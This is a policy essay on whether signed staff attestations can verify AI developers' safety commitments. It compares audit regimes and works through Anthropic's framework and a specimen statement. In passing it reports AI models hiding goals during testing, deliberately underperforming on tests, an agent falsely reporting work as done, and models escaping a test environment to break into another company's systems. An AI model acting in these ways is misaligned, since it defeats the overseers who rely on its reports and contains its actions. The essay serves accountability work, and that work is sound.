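The same objection applies to hiring auditors individually. Under the White House accord and the FRONTIER Act, the developer picks the firm that checks it. The U.S. House bill bars developers from tying an auditor's pay to the result and bars either side from having a financial interest in the other. But an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer. Listed companies also choose their auditors, although a separate board has inspected the audit firms since Sarbanes-Oxley.

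The bill's licensed verifiers would have a stronger reason to be strict. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix. A verifier that kept quiet about a problem would therefore risk its license, provided the department was willing to penalize one of the few firms able to do the work. Congress could further reduce the conflict of interest by having the department assign each developer a verifier and change it every few years. Developers would still pay, but they couldn't choose a firm for its leniency. However, each new verifier would need time to learn how the developer works, and the developer would have to show its most sensitive secrets to more outsiders.

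## Which AI safety commitments signed statements could verify

A signature's value as evidence depends on the conditions of signing. Five conditions account for many of the differences among signing regimes in finance, export control, research and defense: whether the signatory knew the fact firsthand, whether an outside record could contradict them, how likely the statement was to be checked, who was penalized if it was false, and whether the signatory could safely refuse to sign.

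| Who signed, and about what | Firsthand knowledge | Outside record | Likelihood of a check | Who bore the penalty | Safe to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, about accounts | Little | Auditors' tests of the books | High for the accounts, low for the certificate | Executives in law, seldom in practice | No |
| Company insiders, about their trades | Yes | Brokers' records | High for the trade, low for what they knew | The insider | Yes, by not trading |
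| British banks, about staff fitness | Partial | References from past employers | Low | Mostly the employee | Yes, but a colleague may lose a job |
| Foreign buyers, about the use of goods | Yes | The goods themselves | Very low | Often nobody within reach | Only by losing the sale |
| Scientists, about foreign ties | Yes | Published papers | High for suspects, unknown for others | The scientist and the university | Only by giving up the grant |
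| Defense contractors, about cybersecurity | Security staff had it | An assessor's score | Low without a whistleblower | The company | Partly, by filing a lower score |
| Anthropic staff, about what a model could do | Only of their own opinions | Little | METR reviewed the survey | Nobody | Apparently |

Firsthand knowledge is not enough to make a signed statement reliable. A smuggler knows where the servers are going, but the smuggler's signature is close to worthless. A chief executive has seen hardly any of the entries in the company's accounts, but the executive's signature is better evidence because an auditor has tested them.

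Heavy penalties also seem to matter less than checks. Chief executives face up to twenty years in prison for false certification, but it remains uncertain whether certification improved the accounts. The best evidence of changed conduct comes from insiders who needed the general counsel's approval before trading and whose brokers kept separate records of the trades. Outside records help only if someone checks them. Scientists' papers named their foreign employers, for example, but could expose a false grant form only if someone compared the two.

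The seven cases differ too much to prove which condition matters most. Research on industrial pollution comes closer, because inspectors can measure a factory's emissions and compare them with the reported figures.

### Factories that promised to police themselves

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised to look for their own violations and report them. Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, or if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with a poor record were less likely to keep their word. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

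*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a companion study by Toffel and Short, found that, on average, factories that committed to policing themselves later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinized them less. It found strong evidence of both effects among factories with clean records and no evidence of either among those with worse records. Scrutinizing good performers less is a sensible use of inspectors, but it could eventually remove the surveillance that made the promises credible.

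Sites chose whether to make the promise, so neither study can fully separate its effect from existing differences between companies that promise and those that don't. The result about threats may also reflect the kind of company involved, since regulators mostly threaten companies already in trouble. Still, a promise of self-policing seems to be some evidence of compliance when the company has a good record and an active regulator. AI developers have had little time to build such a record, and California's law doesn't provide for routine inspections that would show which of them are credible.

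### The auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for a false report. Despite these safeguards, an audit often cost less than measuring the pollution would have, which suggests that some auditors never took the readings.

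Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment there with 473 factories. About half stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
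- They sent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings had matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of readings for particulates, a common air pollutant, exceeded the legal limit. When engineers repeated the measurements, 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Pollution varies from day to day, so even honest readings would differ somewhat, but chance would not put so many of them just below the limit.

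The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement wasn't simply due to better auditors. The factories also reduced their pollution, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest factories.

These results allow a rough estimate of evidential weight, the ratio of how often an auditor passes a clean reading to how often the auditor passes a dirty one. Suppose auditors passed every clean reading, meaning one truly within the limit. Across all pollutants, 56% of readings under the old system were clean, but auditors passed about 85% of all readings. They must therefore have passed about 65% of the dirty readings, which gives a ratio of about 1.5. Under the new system, 62% were clean and auditors passed 67%, so they passed only about 14% of the dirty readings, which raises the ratio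 to about 7.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, repeat checks do little if a factory can still hire the most lenient auditor, and a factory can bribe an assigned auditor whose work nobody checks.

AI audits currently resemble the old system more than the new one. A new Illinois law, SB 315, requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). A regulator could instead assign the auditor and pay a second team to repeat some of the work. That would help most with claims that two teams can measure in the same way, but many AI safety commitments can't be measured that way.

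### Five kinds of commitment

Some commitments are worded so loosely that a signed statement of compliance could hardly be false. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%. Vague wording often made it hard to tell whether a company had kept a commitment. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible" and Google DeepMind's to use them "as appropriate". An executive at a company that used no outside evaluators could honestly certify compliance with either promise.

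More specific commitments differ in what a signatory could know about them. The examples below come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework.

| Kind | Example | Who could sign | What they could know | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated act | Publish a risk analysis when releasing a significantly more capable model | Head of testing | Which tests ran, on which version, and when | Computing logs and the release record |
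| Universal denial | Models have not been trained with dangerous goals | Leaders of the training teams | What they did, saw and searched for | Complete training logs and data |
| State of a system | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Head of security | Who had access on a given day | Access logs and test break-ins |
| Judgment | Whether the benefits justify the risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Their own view and the objections they read | Written feedback from staff |
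| Future conduct | Delay development in certain conditions if Anthropic is clearly ahead | Chief executive | Their present intention | None until the conditions arise |

Signed statements work best for verifying commitments to do something by a set date. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, according to its update log (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone with the test records could have found the delay. The company then extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. That may have been reasonable, but it meant that a later signatory could truthfully report that testing was on time even if it happened half as often. Anthropic now also promises to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures.

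Whether a dated act is required can depend on someone's judgment. Anthropic has to publish the analysis only if it determines that the new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones. The head of testing can attest to when the tests ran, but whoever made that determination should sign a separate statement about it.

A universal denial is much harder to verify, because a single exception makes it false. The example in the table is Anthropic's recommendation for the whole industry, not a promise about its own models. Anthropic recommends that developers of models able to automate AI research make a strong argument that they have not given those models dangerous goals in training, "deliberately or inadvertently", or that, for some other reason, the models would probably not cause a catastrophe by themselves. No employee can know firsthand that a developer hasn't done this inadvertently.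 The engineers who accidentally put training pressure on Mythos 5's reasoning, for example, presumably didn't know about it at the time.

Testing the finished model can't rule out a hidden goal. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides a goal during tests leaves the same record as one that never had it. If a model can hide a goal this well, a clean test result doesn't change the odds that it has one. They propose adding evidence from inside the model. In one experiment they cite, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. Outside evaluators generally lack the access to run such detectors, and Seth and Sankarapu don't think these methods are sufficient by themselves yet.

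A training leader could still sign a useful statement listing which logs the team searched, what it searched for, and which training runs were missing from the logs. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for training that conflicts with its published principles. If the logs are as complete as planned, the statement could cover nearly all of that work.

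Other denials are easier to verify. Anthropic, for example, promises not to impose non-disparagement clauses that discourage staff from publicly raising safety concerns. Its chief lawyer could search the company's contracts before signing a statement that they contain no such clauses, and any former employee with a copy of one could prove the statement wrong.

A system can change overnight, so a signed statement about model weights should include a time and an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop holding. The statement should also describe the protections themselves, because "We meet ASL-3" could have stayed true in May 2025 while Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 required.

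Good security controls can produce the evidence a signatory needs. In 2024 Anthropic described non-binding plans to give employees only temporary access to model weights, after they justified the request in writing and another employee approved it. A head of security with such a system could count the approvals and compare them with the log of who opened the weight files.

Outsiders can see little of how AI companies protect their model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept their promises to the Biden administration. On protecting model weights, the average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores measure what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, so a company with excellent but secret protections would also get zero. Security therefore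 suits private statements to an assessor, who can test them without publishing details that would help thieves.

Signed statements can't verify judgments in the same way as facts. If a chief executive signs a statement that a model's benefits justify its risks, it is false only if the chief executive doesn't believe it. But the chief executive can also certify how they reached the judgment. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report after receiving written feedback from inside the company. They could certify that they read all the feedback and state how many serious objections they left unresolved. The staff who wrote the objections would know if the number was wrong.

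A signed statement about future conduct is evidence only of what the signatory intends. GovAI recounts that the first version of Anthropic's framework included a commitment to pause if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. An executive could have signed that commitment in complete sincerity, but the company dropped the approach in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though he accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast".

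The current version includes a narrower promise. If Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if the company stops believing that it has a significant lead. A regulator could at most ask for a series of statements about the recent past. Every three months, the chief executive could certify whether the conditions had arisen, what the company did if they had, and whether it had changed the promise.

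### What ten signatures add

A developer might offer signatures from many employees instead of one. The additional signatures can help a lot or very little, depending on how each employee knows what they are signing.

Suppose ten engineers sign a statement that the company monitored every one of its AI agents last month. If 98% of people would sign such a statement when it is true and 70% would sign it when it is false, each signature has an evidential weight of 1.4 (98 divided by 70). If the ten checked independently, an outsider can multiply their weights to get a combined weight of about 29 (1.4 to the tenth power). That would raise the outsider's confidence from 80% to more than 99%.

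Now suppose that all ten engineers looked at the same dashboard, which shows a green light when monitoring is complete. If the dashboard is wrong, all ten will be wrong. The other nine statements therefore add nothing to the first, and the combined weight is still about 1.4. The outsider's confidence rises only to about 85%. If five engineers used the dashboard and five used a separate set of computing records, the weight would be about 2.

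A form should therefore ask signatories how they know their statements are true. An assessor could also interview them separately and ask each to show what they looked at. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider interviews and whistleblower programs likely to be effective for checking a wide range of claims. They focus mainly on agreements between governments, but interviews inside a company would work just as well for revealing that signatories had relied on the same dashboard.

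Dividing knowledge among signatories creates a different problem. If ten people each sign for a different part of the monitoring system, their signatures don't reinforce each other, because the whole claim is true only if every part is. If an outsider is 98% confident in each part and the parts fail independently, confidence in the whole is only about 82%. There may also be a part that nobody signed for, so someone has to list all the parts and sign that the list is complete.

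A refusal to sign is stronger evidence than a signature. In this example, 2% of people refuse to sign a true statement and 30% refuse to sign a false one, so a refusal is fifteen times more likely if the statement is false. Nine independent signatures and one refusal together favor the statement by a factor of only about 1.4, the same as a single signature. If the company quietly replaces the person who refused with someone who signs, outsiders will see ten signatures and calculate a factor of 29, but the correct figure is about 1.9. The company should therefore have to disclose how many people it asked.

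### Shares, secrets and AI agents

Employees who own shares in their company have a common reason to sign. If admitting a failure would delay a product or a stock market listing, they all stand to lose money, so their signatures aren't independent even if each person checked a different record. Anthropic doesn't allow outside reviewers of its risk reports to have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Few of its own staff could meet that standard. Excluding shareholders would exclude the people who know most, so it would be better to have signatories declare their holdings and to find at least one person without shares who can check the same fact. Owning shares also makes a refusal to sign more convincing, because the person is acting against their own financial interest.

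Confidentiality agreements can hide the reason for a refusal. An engineer may decline to sign because of a flaw in a secret training method and be unable to tell anyone outside the company what it is. Anthropic's promise about non-disparagement clauses doesn't solve this, because it protects the right to criticize but not to reveal technical secrets. An assessor inside the company could hear the full explanation and publish a version without the secret. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors keep editorial control and tell readers whether anything the company removed affects the conclusions.

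Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its framework anonymously and to more than one recipient, so nobody has to go through the officer responsible for the framework. An employee who refuses to sign a statement can't be anonymous, since the company knows whose signature is missing. A form that let signers note exceptions, like New York's cybersecurity form, would make it easier to speak up.

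AI agents now do some of the work that employees would sign for. If an agent runs a safety test overnight and summarizes the result, no employee has firsthand knowledge of it. Mythos 5 wrongly reported work as done or verified in about 2% of the uses Anthropic sampled. At that rate, 200 test reports would include three or four false ones, though the rate for safety tests could be quite different.

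Checking the work of AI agents can require using other AI agents. Last summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly see relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

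A person who assigns a task to an AI agent can honestly sign a statement about the instructions and permissions they gave it and whatever they checked afterwards. An assessor can then compare the statement with the agent's activity log, provided the agent can't edit the log.

### A specimen statement

Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment specify in advance what evidence would show that a company had met it. The invented statement below does this for a claim that something was done on a particular date, the kind of claim that signatures suit best. Annex A would list the tests, the number of attempts for each question, and how closely repeated results must match.

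> I lead the biological-risk testing team. Section 2 of our safety framework, version 5.1, requires us to run the 14 tests in Annex A before release. On March 3, 2027, I opened the computing log for each test. All 14 finished between February 12 and 27, on model build 7c41. I checked that the build number matches the one in the release order of March 2. AI agents ran 11 of the tests. I reran four of those, which the outside assessor picked at random, and the results matched within the limits in Annex A. Tests 6 and 9 used fewer attempts per question than Annex A specifies. I did not examine whether the model was deliberately underperforming. I own shares in the company. I have sent this statement directly to the assessor. It no longer applies if the company changes the model.

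The team leader knows nearly all of this firsthand. The assessor can compare the dates with computing records that the testing team doesn't control, and the leader knows that the assessor chose which tests to repeat. The leader can also disclose the problem with tests 6 and 9 without refusing to sign. If the law punished both the person who lied and the company that pressed for the lie, the statement would do well on all five conditions in the comparison.

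This check could still fail. If one of the agents' 11 reports was false, a random choice of four would include it only 36% of the time. The assessor could ask for all 11, but some tests are expensive to repeat. The logs might also be wrong. In the Super Micro case, according to prosecutors, inspectors counted servers whose serial-number stickers somebody had moved, and a build number could similarly be attached to the wrong model. The assessor would need to confirm independently that build 7c41 is the model customers are using.

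The company could also make Annex A easier to satisfy by cutting its list from, say, 20 tests to 14. The signed statement would be just as true, so the assessor should receive every earlier version of the annex. By the tenth release, the team leader may also be copying the last statement out of habit and changing the dates, especially if nobody has ever questioned one. Copying is more likely to be caught if the assessor occasionally asks to watch the leader open the logs.

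The most likely failure may be that a press office shortens the leader's signed statement to "our safety team has certified the model". The leader attests only that 14 tests ran, not that the model passed them or is safe, and acknowledges that the model might have underperformed on purpose. To prevent such a summary, the company could agree to publish the full text whenever it mentions the statement.
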